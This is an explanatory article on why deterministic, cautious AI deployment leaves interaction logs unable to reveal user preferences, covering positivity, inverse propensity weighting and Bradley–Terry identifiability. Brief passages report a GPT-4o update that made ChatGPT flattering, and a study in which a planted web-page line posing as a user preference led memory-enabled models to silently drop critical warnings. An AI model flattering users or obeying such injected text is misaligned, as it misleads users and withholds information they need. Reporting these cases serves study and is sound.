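# How cautious deployment makes user preferences unidentifiable from interaction logs

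## What interaction logs record and how cautious systems produce them

An interaction log records a deployed system's exchanges with people: what someone asked, what the system did and how the person reacted. Developers of AI assistants study these logs to learn what users prefer, and they train later versions partly on the result. But the logs contain reactions only to the answers people received, not to the answers the system could have given instead. A longer log doesn't fix this if the assistant always gives the answer it rates best, because reactions to alternatives are recorded only when the assistant varies its answers to similar requests.

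Suppose half of an assistant's users ask for a fact, such as the boiling point of ethanol, and half ask for help with a personal decision, such as whether to accept a job in another city. The assistant always answers the factual questions briefly and the personal ones at length, and 80% of users in each group are satisfied. Its logs contain no evidence of how satisfied either group would have been with answers of the other length.

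| Share of users satisfied | Brief answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quick fact | 80% | ? |
| Personal decision | ? | 80% |

The set-up is simple but plausible. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes a verbosity setting with the values low, medium and high. A programmer who always set it to low for look-ups and high for advice would get a log roughly like this one.

### One row of the log

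The context is what the system knows when it acts, such as the request and the user's history. An option, usually called an "action" or "arm" in the technical literature, is one thing the system could do in that context, such as give a brief answer, give a long one, ask a question or stay silent. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each option in each context. The logging policy is the one that produced the log, and a target policy is a different one that someone wants to evaluate from that log. The propensity is the probability that the logging policy assigned to the option it chose. The reward is a number that represents the user's reaction, here 1 for satisfied and 0 for not satisfied.

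| Context | Option taken | Propensity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether to accept a job in another city; no earlier messages | Long answer | 1.0 | 1 |

In *Exploration for Evaluation and Optimization*, Langford (2017) asks engineers to collect the same four fields: context, action, reward and probability. Langford's sample row has a probability of 0.5, so the system would have taken a different action on the same input half the time. Every row in the assistant's log has a probability of 1, meaning the assistant would always have taken the logged action on that input.

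*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) defines a policy's value as the average reward over the contexts that arrive and the options the policy picks. The logging policy's value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. A target policy that answers everything briefly has a value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × q, where q is the share of people with a personal decision whom a brief answer would have satisfied, a figure the log does not contain.

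### What stands in for satisfaction

The example assumes that the log records satisfaction directly. Real logs record behaviour, and somebody has to decide what the behaviour means.

Explicit ratings are the easiest signal to interpret and the scarcest. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that only 1–3% of users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta found that users attached a heart emoji to about 0.1% of chatbot messages. The hearts clustered in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. Users rarely gave hearts to refusals, even valid ones, so a model that Han and colleagues trained to predict hearts sometimes penalized valid refusals. The other signals they list include whether the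 user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message and whether the user returns the next day.

Accepting a suggestion or copying an answer is more common, but a user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the observed signal as a product, Y = Y\* × T, where Y\* is 1 if the user liked the answer and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it. People copy good factual answers into their documents but hardly ever copy a good conversation. Suppose 80% of fact-seekers and 80% of advice-seekers are satisfied, but half of the satisfied fact-seekers copy their answer and only one in twenty of the satisfied advice-seekers do. The copy rates are then 40% and 4%. Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates liking and readiness to act together, and they tested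 it on rating datasets with simulated copying. They prove it unbiased if its estimates of who belongs to which group are correct, but this assumes much of what the method is meant to find out.

Follow-up messages carry more content. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations turn by turn, using categories from earlier work: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake with or without a correction, asking for something that was missing, and giving praise. At later turns, more than half of the user messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. *DRIFT* (2025) likewise starts from the premise that real-world data contains plenty of dissatisfaction and repeated user edits but few clear successes. Liu and colleagues also found that some of the praise came from users encouraging a model to continue a harmful task. Sorting such messages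 at scale is error-prone. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini correctly distinguished positive, negative and absent feedback only 55% of the time on the fully labelled conversations.

Abandonment is probably the hardest signal to interpret. Someone who leaves after a one-line answer about ethanol most likely has what they came for, but someone who leaves after six paragraphs about a job offer may be grateful, bored or annoyed. Finer measurement helps a little. When Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid participants, their accuracy at predicting which of two answers a participant preferred rose from 55%, with the text alone, to 64%. But they also note that each new round of training requires showing the new answers to users, because there is no behavior to record for an answer nobody saw. This limitation applies to every signal in a log.

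### Reactions that nobody sees

Statisticians describe the missing part with potential outcomes. They treat a person who asks about the job offer as having two potential reactions, R(brief) and R(long), one for each reply the assistant could give. The log records the reaction to the reply the assistant picks, and the other stays hypothetical. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this idea to language model data. It assumes that each person has a potential preference for every pair of answers to every prompt, while the dataset contains only the preference for the pair the person saw.

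*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) contrasts interaction logs with ordinary supervised learning, where the dataset includes the correct answers, so any prediction can be graded. A log records feedback only on the prediction the system displayed. Side-by-side displays, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among the company's test metrics, come closest to recording reactions to two answers at once, but they still cover only the two answers shown.

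The 80% who liked their brief fact therefore include people who would have been equally happy with a long answer and people who would have hated one. Assigning the length at random would reveal what share of users likes each length, but not which users like both.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions under which recorded reactions can, on average, stand in for unrecorded ones. Consistency requires that the logged reaction is the one the person has to that answer. Douglas and colleagues point out that this can fail when a page shows several recommendations or when users influence one another. Unconfoundedness requires that nothing hidden affects both the answer a person gets and how the person reacts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask niche questions, receive answers full of jargon and also happen to like jargon, so a careless analyst would conclude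 that jargon pleases people in general. Positivity requires that every option has some chance of occurring in every context. The running example meets consistency because each user sees one answer, and unconfoundedness because the assistant chooses the answer's length from the kind of request alone, but it fails positivity.

### Too little data and the wrong data

Suppose the log holds 100 quick-fact requests, and 80 of the users were satisfied. The standard error is four percentage points, so the true share of satisfied users could easily be 76% or 84%. With 10,000 requests, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, so more data solves this estimation problem.

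Neither the 100 rows nor the 10,000 contain any information about what share of the same users a long answer would have satisfied. The log would look the same whether the share was 20% or 95%. The share is unidentifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

Agarwal and Kakade (2019) cover both problems in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, a lecture on judging a target policy from a log. They show that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows if the logging policy sometimes takes the target's options, but no plausible estimate exists if it never does. If the two policies systematically disagree on a fraction ε of contexts, a bias of the order of ε is in general unavoidable. The assistant and the always-brief policy disagree on half of all contexts, so ε is one half.

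Reducing one of these two problems can worsen the other. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommender with 10,000 possible items and a target policy that spreads its choices over the ten best. A logging policy that picked uniformly among all 10,000 left nothing unidentifiable, but it needed 100,000 observations to match the accuracy that a logging policy concentrated on ten promising items reached with 1,000. A narrow log is therefore efficient for judging policies that resemble the one that produced it, but it contains no data on items outside the ten.

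Software will still fill the empty cells with numbers. Langford shows this with a table much like the assistant's, in which a deployed policy always takes one action in the first context and the other action in the second. The observed rewards are 0.8 and 0.2. A fitted model predicts 0.5 for both untried combinations, whose true rewards are 1 and 0.3. The data neither support nor contradict the 0.5 predictions.

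### How a deployment becomes cautious

Engineers usually leave cells in a log empty unintentionally, through individually sensible decisions that each move probability towards a favoured option and away from the rest.

The simplest cautious policy is to always choose the top-rated answer. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) describes commercial translation services as risk-averse, displaying and logging only the most probable translation. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) explains that trying another translation means showing some customer a worse one. Operators also wanted to test any update offline before releasing it to the public. More recently, Douglas and colleagues described a similar motive for a streaming service, which wants to serve its users about as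 well while collecting data as it did before.

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a list of probabilities, and its temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token. Anthropic recommends low values for analytical and multiple-choice tasks, where variety mostly adds errors, and warns that even zero does not make the output fully deterministic. Two other settings limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely ones up to a chosen total probability. Both are meant to remove the "long tail" of improbable responses, since one odd word can spoil an answer. A token beyond the cut-off has exactly zero probability at that step.

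Developers have less control over these settings than they used to. Anthropic's models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature other than 1 and no longer accept the cut-offs in any meaningful form, although Anthropic's *Release notes* from late 2026 still mention non-default values for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message with the same temperature restriction. Developers who want predictable behaviour from such models have to use other means, such as instructions or a fixed verbosity setting.

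A system with a confidence threshold shows the user nothing when its estimate of an output's quality falls below that threshold. Tools that suggest code as a programmer types are a familiar example. They withhold low-scoring suggestions because a bad one interrupts the programmer, and a run of them teaches people to ignore the tool. The log then contains no reactions to the withheld suggestions, including good ones that the system underrated.

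Refusing or asking a clarifying question is another safe default. A refusal avoids harm when a request looks dangerous, and a question avoids a long answer to something the user did not mean. Liu and colleagues found refusals in about 2.5% of responses in one large collection of chats and under 1% in another, so refusals remove little data overall, but the loss is uneven. If an assistant always refuses a certain kind of request, the log has no user reactions to helpful answers to those requests.

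Finally, developers keep a new model close to one they have already tested. Han and colleagues did this with a KL penalty, a deduction from the training score that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, which is the model it started from. An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 shows why developers do this. It made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, although the offline tests had looked good and the small group of users in a live trial had liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout was complete, and could do so quickly because it had an earlier version to return to.

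This last kind of caution leaves room for experiments. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions of Meta's chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each, and the version they had trained most strongly to earn heart reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline. But all three versions had started from the same model, under the same kind of penalty for departing from it, and they differed most visibly in how positive and bubbly their tone was.

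## Why a log without alternatives fits opposite preferences

The assistant's log fails positivity, a condition from the statistics of treatments that nobody assigned at random. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, consider people who each receive one of two treatments. The propensity score is a person's probability of receiving treatment 1, given everything recorded about them beforehand. Under two conditions, comparing people who have the same score but received different treatments gives the correct average effect for people with that score. The first is unconfoundedness, from the previous section, and the second is positivity, which here means that the score is strictly between 0 and 1 for every combination of recorded characteristics.

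An assistant usually has more than two options, so the condition needs a more general form. The logging policy chooses option a in context x with probability π₀(a | x), and the target policy chooses it with probability π(a | x).

- Positivity: π₀(a | x) > 0 for every option a and every context x that can arrive.
- Overlap: π₀(a | x) > 0 wherever π(a | x) > 0, in every context x that can arrive.

Papers often use "positivity" and "overlap" interchangeably. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026), for instance, defines overlap and lists positivity as another name for it. The distinction is useful because positivity depends only on the log, while overlap also depends on what one wants to learn from it. A log in which the assistant never refuses a factual question fails positivity, but one can still use it to evaluate any policy that also never refuses factual questions.

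In the running example, the only target policy that has overlap with the log is the assistant's own.

A propensity of zero is a worse problem than a small one because it makes the mean undefined. An analyst estimates how people with a personal decision react to brief answers by averaging the reactions of those who received them. If nobody could receive a brief answer, the sum of the reactions and the number of people are both zero.

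### Options that could not occur and options that did not

A gap in a log can have two causes that look the same in the data. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) illustrate this in *Positivity* with a table of 246 people in four groups, building on a distinction that Westreich and Cole drew in 2010. In one group, all 15 people took the action under study. Perhaps people in that group cannot avoid it, or perhaps each of them had a 1% chance of avoiding it and none happened to. In the second case, there would be an 86% chance that all 15 took the action.

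Zivich and colleagues call an impossible option a violation of deterministic positivity, and a possible option missing from the sample a violation of stochastic positivity. They connect deterministic violations with identification and stochastic ones with estimation. More data can fix only stochastic violations. With 500 people in the group, the probability that an option with a 1% probability never occurs falls to 0.7%, but an impossible option would still be absent with 500 million.

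Epidemiologists need outside knowledge to tell which kind they have. Doctors do not knowingly give penicillin to allergic patients, but mistakes happen, so the true probability is small but not zero, and the analyst has to judge whether it is too small to use. An assistant's engineer can instead check the propensities, if the system recorded them. A value of 1.0 means that the alternatives could not occur, while 0.99 means that a longer log will contain some.

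Even when more data can fix a lack of overlap, the fix can be slow. Zivich and colleagues point out that it doesn't work when the context includes a continuous measurement such as exact age, because no two people then share a context. The same problem arises for an assistant whose context includes a user's whole history. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, explain that recording more about each person makes it more plausible that nothing hidden drives both treatment and response, but also makes overlap harder to satisfy, since people who received different treatments may differ on some recorded characteristic. Analysts then have to use a statistical model to borrow information across similar contexts, and the answer depends partly on the model. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials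 are* (2021) argues that even when the data would in principle determine an effect, there may be no estimator that is reliably accurate at any given sample size.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose a logging policy always chooses option 1 and somebody wants to use its log to evaluate a policy that always chooses option 2. Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) call this case hopeless in *Exploration Scavenging*. Their Theorem 1 shows that a log may be inadequate even if it contains many examples of every option.

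The proof uses a small example with two contexts, 0 and 1, which arrive equally often, and two options, also numbered 0 and 1. The logging policy picks the option whose number matches the context, and the policy being evaluated always picks the other. Rewards are deterministic, and two worlds, D and D′, assign them as follows.

| Context | Option in the log | Option 0 in D | Option 1 in D | Option 0 in D′ | Option 1 in D′ |
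|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both worlds, every row of the log records either option 0 with reward 0 in context 0, or option 1 with reward 1 in context 1. The opposite policy takes option 1 in context 0 and option 0 in context 1. Its reward in both contexts is 0 in D and 1 in D′, so its value is also 0 in D and 1 in D′. This is the largest possible difference, because rewards run from 0 to 1.

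No analysis of the log can distinguish D from D′. The probability of a row is the probability of the context, times the propensity, times the probability of the reward given the context and the option. The first two factors are the same in both worlds, and the third differs only for combinations whose propensity is zero. Every possible log is therefore equally probable in D and D′. Whatever number an analyst computes from the log, its distances from 0 and 1 add up to at least 1, so its average error is at least one half in at least one of the two worlds. Guessing 0.5 without looking at the log already keeps the error to one half in both.

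In this construction, the logging policy uses each option half the time, but the log never includes either option in the context where the other policy would use it. Overall counts of each option cannot reveal this gap.

The running example has the same structure. Half of the assistant's answers are brief. Everyone who receives a brief answer asked for a fact, and 80% of them are satisfied, so the log doesn't show that brief answers would satisfy 80% of people in general. Here are two worlds that would produce this log.

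| Share of users satisfied | Brief answer, world A | Long answer, world A | Brief answer, world B | Long answer, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fact | 80% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Personal decision | 0% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The assistant gives brief answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones, which matches length to request perfectly in world A but is the wrong way round in world B. Reversing the lengths would satisfy nobody in A and everybody in B. The assistant's current policy satisfies 80% of users in both worlds and produces the same log.

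Less extreme worlds than A and B also fit the log. Suppose the analyst assumes that long answers raise or lower satisfaction by the same number of points in both groups. This is a strong assumption, and it rules out A and B. The log still fits a world in which long answers do better by ten points everywhere, so that they would satisfy 90% of fact-seekers and brief ones would satisfy 70% of advice-seekers. It also fits a world in which brief answers do better by ten points everywhere, so that long ones would satisfy 70% of fact-seekers and brief ones would satisfy 90% of advice-seekers. Even if the log covered millions of users, the analyst could not tell from it whether they prefer long answers or brief ones.

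Recent work on AI systems that act in several steps reaches the same result. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves it for systems that route a problem through different components. The paper's remedy is either an assumption that links the untried options to the tried ones or an intervention that gives the untried ones some probability. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) notes that PPO, a common training method, does not guarantee overlap. PPO limits how far the new policy's probabilities can move from the old ones, but only for actions that occurred in the data, so the trained policy can still favour an action that the old one never took.

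### When the choice ignores the context

Langford and colleagues also prove a positive result, Theorem 3, that doesn't require the logging policy to be random. The policy may follow a fixed schedule or react to earlier events, but it must choose its option without regard to the current context.

The estimate is simple. Go through the log and keep the rows in which the target policy would have chosen the same option as the logging policy. Divide each reward by the number of times that the logging policy used that option in the whole log, and add up the results. With rewards between 0 and 1, k options, T rows and T(a) uses of option a, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than the sum over the options of

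√(2 ln(2kT/δ) / T(a)).

Suppose the assistant answered every odd-numbered request briefly and every even-numbered one at length, regardless of content. After 10,000 requests it would have used each length 5,000 times, and by the theorem, the estimated value of any policy would be within 0.15 of its true value with 95% confidence. After a million requests, the margin would be 0.017. These bounds are conservative, and the typical error would be smaller.

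The alternating assistant and the original one both give brief answers half the time, but to different people. When the choice ignores the context, the people who get brief answers are a representative sample of everyone, so about half of them have a personal decision to make. The propensity π₀(a | x) is then the same in every context, so any option that occurs at all has a positive probability in all of them. The construction in Theorem 1 meets every condition of Theorem 3 except this one.

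The result also assumes that requests come from the same distribution throughout. If an assistant gave short answers on weekdays and long ones at weekends, and people asked more personal questions at weekends, any difference in their reactions could be due to the questions rather than the length of the answers.

Commercial systems rarely ignore the context. Langford and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a company has run several policies one after another. Each policy may depend on the context, as long as the choice of which policy to run did not. The log can then be used to evaluate any policy that, in each context, picks an option that at least one of the old policies would have picked there. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) gives the example of a system that always shows advertisement a on Monday and advertisement b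 on Tuesday. For this purpose, it is equivalent to a system that chooses between them by tossing a coin.

The log of an assistant that has gone through several versions may therefore contain more variety than any one version would produce. If last year's version answered personal questions briefly, the cell for short answers to personal questions is no longer empty. The cell for long answers to factual questions stays empty if both versions answered factual questions briefly. Strehl and colleagues also assume that the policies don't depend on the data used to evaluate them, which is often untrue of systems that learn from their own logs.

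### Reweighting the log

When the logging policy does respond to the context but leaves some chance for alternatives, the standard tool is inverse propensity weighting. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, trace it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The derivation takes one step. Let p(x) be the probability of context x and m(x, a) the average reward of option a in that context. The value of the target policy is

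V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) m(x, a).

Multiplying and dividing each term by the propensity gives

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × m(x, a).

The second line averages the reward times the ratio in square brackets over the contexts and options that the logging policy produces. An analyst can estimate this average from the log by multiplying each recorded reward by its ratio, or weight, and dividing the total by the number of rows. Under overlap, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many such logs equals the true value.

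Suppose the assistant gave brief answers to 10% of personal questions, and these satisfied 60% of the people who got them. Someone wants to evaluate a target policy of answering everything briefly. Of 1,000 requests, about 500 would be factual. Both policies treat these alike, so each gets a weight of 1, and the roughly 400 that ended in satisfaction contribute 400. Of the 500 personal requests, about 50 got brief answers. Each has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and 30 of them ended in satisfaction, which contributes 300. The personal requests that got long answers have a weight of zero because the target policy would never give long answers. The estimate is 700/1,000 = 0.7, which matches the true value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

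Dividing by the propensity is legitimate only if it isn't zero. Without overlap, the log has no rows for some of the terms in the sum, and the estimator in effect enters a zero for each. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, derive the resulting bias, writing it as a sum over the unsupported options, those with π₀(a | x) = 0:

bias = −Σₓ p(x) Σ π(a | x) m(x, a).

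The estimate is too low by exactly the reward that the target policy would earn on options the log doesn't support. The original assistant never answers personal questions briefly, so its log yields an estimate of 0.4 for the always-brief policy. The policy's true value could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, depending on the unlogged reward for brief answers to personal questions. The estimate for the policy that swaps the two lengths is 0, which is correct in world A and wrong by the maximum amount in world B.

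A zero is not always a pessimistic guess. Suppose the engineers record a satisfied user as 0 and a dissatisfied one as −1, instead of 1 and 0. The users haven't changed, but the always-brief policy now looks better than the current assistant, with an estimate of −0.1 against the assistant's value of −0.2, because the estimator treats every brief answer to a personal question as a complete success. With the original scores, the always-brief policy looked much worse, at 0.4 against 0.8. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead a system that learns by maximizing the estimate. Rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, and the bad one makes at least 60% of its choices where the log has no support. The learner may pick the bad policy, however much data it has.

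The analyst can at least detect the shortfall from the average weight. Under overlap the average is 1, but for the always-brief policy on the original log it is one half, because the log supports only half of that policy's choices. The shortfall can be much larger in systems that show ranked lists. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, give an example with three items, which have six possible orders. The logging policy always shows the same order, and the new policy shows that order 10% of the time. The estimator then counts no reward for the other 90%.

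### Small propensities

As the propensity falls toward zero, the estimate remains unbiased but becomes too noisy to be useful. We can see this by returning to the always-brief policy, with 10,000 requests and a true value of 0.70, and varying the probability that the assistant answers a personal question briefly.

| Probability of a brief answer to a personal question | Expected number of such rows | Average estimate | Standard error |
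|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.70 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.70 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.70 | 0.055 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.70 | 0.173 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.005 |

At a propensity of 0.1%, five rows carry a weight of 1,000 each, so one more or one fewer satisfied user among them moves the estimate by a tenth. The variance is roughly proportional to one over the propensity, so it increases without limit as the propensity approaches zero. At zero, the estimate is wrong by 0.30 but has the lowest standard error in the table, so an analyst who looked only at the error bars would prefer the log with no alternatives.

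A better estimator can improve on these figures, but in general not by much. With only two kinds of request, the analyst could average the reactions within each cell, which at a probability of 1% would cut the standard error from 0.055 to about 0.035. This works because the same two contexts keep recurring. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík prove that when contexts practically never repeat and the analyst has no trustworthy model of how rewards depend on them, no estimator can beat inverse propensity weighting by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

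Engineers often limit the weights instead. Strehl and colleagues raise any propensity below a chosen threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the weights in the 0.1% row fall from 1,000 to 100 and the standard error falls from 0.173 to 0.018. But the average estimate also falls, from 0.70 to 0.43, because brief answers to personal questions now get only a tenth of their correct weight. If the propensities are correct and rewards are never negative, the estimate can be too low on average but not too high. Underestimating may be safer when deciding whether to release a new policy, but it favours whatever the old system already did.

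### Long interactions

An assistant makes a choice at every turn of a conversation, so small differences between two policies multiply. Suppose an assistant answers briefly with probability two thirds at each turn, and an analyst wants to know how people would react if it were brief throughout. Only 0.03% of the logged conversations with 20 turns would consist entirely of brief answers, and each of those would carry a weight of 3,325 in the estimate.

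The same difficulty arises in medicine when patients receive a long series of treatments. A 2023 review, *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, cites an attempt by Gottesman and colleagues to find the best treatment for sepsis from the records of 3,855 patients. The effective sample size, roughly the number of patients whose whole history matched the proposed treatment, was a few dozen.

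Stitching together pieces of different conversations can't always make up for the lack of a complete example of the target policy at work. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves that this approach can fail when the logging policy's choices depend on its earlier ones, even if the situation at each turn is simple and the log covers every situation well.

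Jajoo's example is a walk along two lanes that look identical until the end, when the reward is 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1. At each step the walker either continues in its lane or goes through one of two gates, which lead to lane 0 and lane 1. The two candidate worlds differ only in which lane the walker enters if it continues at the first step. The target policy always continues, so it stays in that lane, and its value is 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other.

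The logging policy picks each of the three actions with equal probability at the first step. After that, with probability two thirds it chooses the gate it used last, or continues if it has not used one yet, and it chooses each of the other actions with probability one sixth. Every action therefore has at least a one-in-six chance at every step, and after the first step the walker is in each lane at least a third of the time. Despite this apparently excellent coverage, only walks with no gates carry information about the one fact that distinguishes the two worlds, because going through any gate erases it. For a walk of H stages, the share of such walks is (1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2).

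So the number of logged walks needed to estimate the target's value to within 1/8, at a fixed confidence, grows in proportion to (3/2)^H, even if the analyst has complete descriptions of both candidate worlds and unlimited computing power. Jajoo had the proof checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

| Horizon H | (3/2)^H | Share of informative walks | Walks needed for 90% success |
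|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 in 77 | about 490 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 1 in 4,434 | 28,441 |
| 40 | 11.1 million | 1 in 14.7 million | about 95 million |

Jajoo's exact result is 28,441, and the other two figures in that column scale it by the share of informative walks. Jajoo built the example as a worst case, so most real conversations should be easier to learn from. But its main feature, that the assistant's choices depend on its history, is fairly common, because an assistant that sees its own earlier answers will often continue in the same style.

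This is a limit of estimation, not of identification. At any fixed horizon, a walk with no gates has a probability above zero, so a long enough log would eventually determine the answer, and Jajoo gives the best possible method for estimating it. In the two worlds of Langford and colleagues, no log of any length would be enough. The practical difference may be slight for someone with a 40-turn conversation and a finite number of users. The remedy in both cases is to collect data on the actions that the log rarely or never contains, which can take little data. If the walker followed the target policy, seven walks would be enough for 90% success at any horizon, because each would take the path that the log almost never contains.

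## Which preferences an assistant's log can and cannot reveal

A developer needs to collect data on missing options only for questions whose answers differ among the worlds that fit the log. In Worlds A and B from the previous section, long answers satisfy the same number of advice-seekers, but brief ones would satisfy different numbers. The developer can therefore learn from the log how many advice-seekers long answers satisfy, but not how many brief ones would.

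| What someone wants to learn | What the log would have to contain | In the assistant's log? |
|---|---|---|
| How many advice-seekers are satisfied with long answers | Advice-seekers' reactions to long answers | Yes |
| Whether advice-seekers would prefer brief answers | Advice-seekers' reactions to both lengths | No |
| Whether people like the assistant's cheerful tone | Reactions to at least two tones | No |
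| Whether a withheld suggestion would have helped | Reactions to that suggestion from times when the system showed it | No |
| How one user's taste differs from the average | That user's reactions to several kinds of answer | No |

The "yes" in the top row still applies when an analyst breaks satisfaction down by anything the context records, for example to check whether it is lower among new users or has fallen since the spring. If people return often, the analyst can also tell whether every user is satisfied four times out of five, or whether four fifths of users are always satisfied and the rest never are. In the second case, the analyst still can't tell what would please the unsatisfied fifth, because those users have only ever received one kind of answer.

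An assistant can withhold part of an answer as well as a whole suggestion, such as the code completions that the editor Cursor hides. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports tests of five models that save users' preferences between sessions. When a web page contained a planted line that posed as the user's preference, two of the models saved it every time and then dropped critical information from most later answers. Most of the omissions left no sign that anything was missing. A user who doesn't know that a warning was left out cannot object, and may well rate the answer highly.

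### A baseline and an answer that always arrive together

Some algebra makes the gap precise. Suppose satisfaction is a baseline b(x), which depends on the kind of request, plus a value v(a), which depends on the answer:

m(x, a) = b(x) + v(a).

The assistant's answer is a function of the context, a = f(x), so the log contains only the averages

m(x, f(x)) = b(x) + v(f(x)).

Suppose we add any number g(a) to the value v(a) of each answer a and subtract g(f(x)) from each baseline b(x). Every sum stays the same, so an analyst can recover the sums but not the baselines and values that make them up.

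Suppose that 90% of fact-seekers and 70% of advice-seekers were satisfied, instead of 80% of each. These figures fit equally well if people prefer brief answers, if length makes no difference and factual requests are easier to satisfy, or if long answers are worth ten points more than brief ones and requests for advice are thirty points harder to satisfy. A product team that concluded people prefer brief answers could therefore be wrong. Controlling for the kind of request in a regression doesn't help, because every factual request got a brief answer and every request for advice got a long one.

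If the assistant sometimes answered factual questions at length, the analyst could measure v(long) − v(brief) among fact-seekers and, under this model, apply the result to advice-seekers. The second step depends entirely on the assumption that length has the same effect in both groups, which is false in world A.

### Traits that every answer shares

If the assistant is always cheerful, the value of cheerfulness is part of every sum in the log, and no analyst can separate it from the baselines. Asking people to compare two of its answers side by side doesn't help either, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain. In the standard set-up, an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and people's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards. With length L and cheerfulness c as the features, and weights w₁ and w₂, that difference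 is

w₁(L₁ − L₂) + w₂(c₁ − c₂).

When both answers are equally cheerful, the second term is zero for any value of w₂, so people would make the same choices whether they loved the tone or hated it.

The PRISM dataset shows how much can be measured when answers differ. Its 1,396 participants rated answers from 21 language models, with up to four models answering the same opening prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the answers within each conversation, which cancels whatever they have in common. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, and the same increase in lists and headings with 1.9 more. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.1 fewer points. These are only associations, since nobody assigned the features at random, but a single assistant's log can provide even that much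 only for features that vary across its answers to similar requests. Meta's three chatbots provided some evidence about tone because their tones differed.

### Comparisons that never meet

Developers usually turn choices between answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to work by Zermelo in 1929. Each option i has a utility uᵢ, and the probability that a person chooses i over j is

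σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For a language model, the options are answers to a prompt x, and the utility is a learned reward r(x, a). People compare answers to the same prompt. If someone adds a constant c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x, the constant cancels:

[r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, a′) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, a′).

Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to an arbitrary constant for each context. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, points out that this is harmless for choosing an answer, since the constant changes neither the choice probabilities nor which answer ranks highest. But such comparisons cannot show whether advice-seekers are worse served than fact-seekers. They also cannot show whether an answer is better than silence unless silence was one of the options compared.

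A more damaging ambiguity arises within a single context. Suppose people have compared four answers to the same question, but only A with B and C with D. They choose A over B 73% of the time, which implies a gap of 1 between their utilities, and C over D 88% of the time, which implies a gap of 2. More than one set of utilities fits these choices.

| | A | B | C | D | A over B | C over D | A over C |
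|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 73% | 88% | 2% |
| Second set | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

Almost everyone would choose C over A in one set and A over C in the other. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) puts it, "no amount of data" can rank items from groups that people never compare with each other. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) restates the exact condition, which is a classical result. The model determines all the differences in utility if and only if a chain of comparisons links every option to every other.

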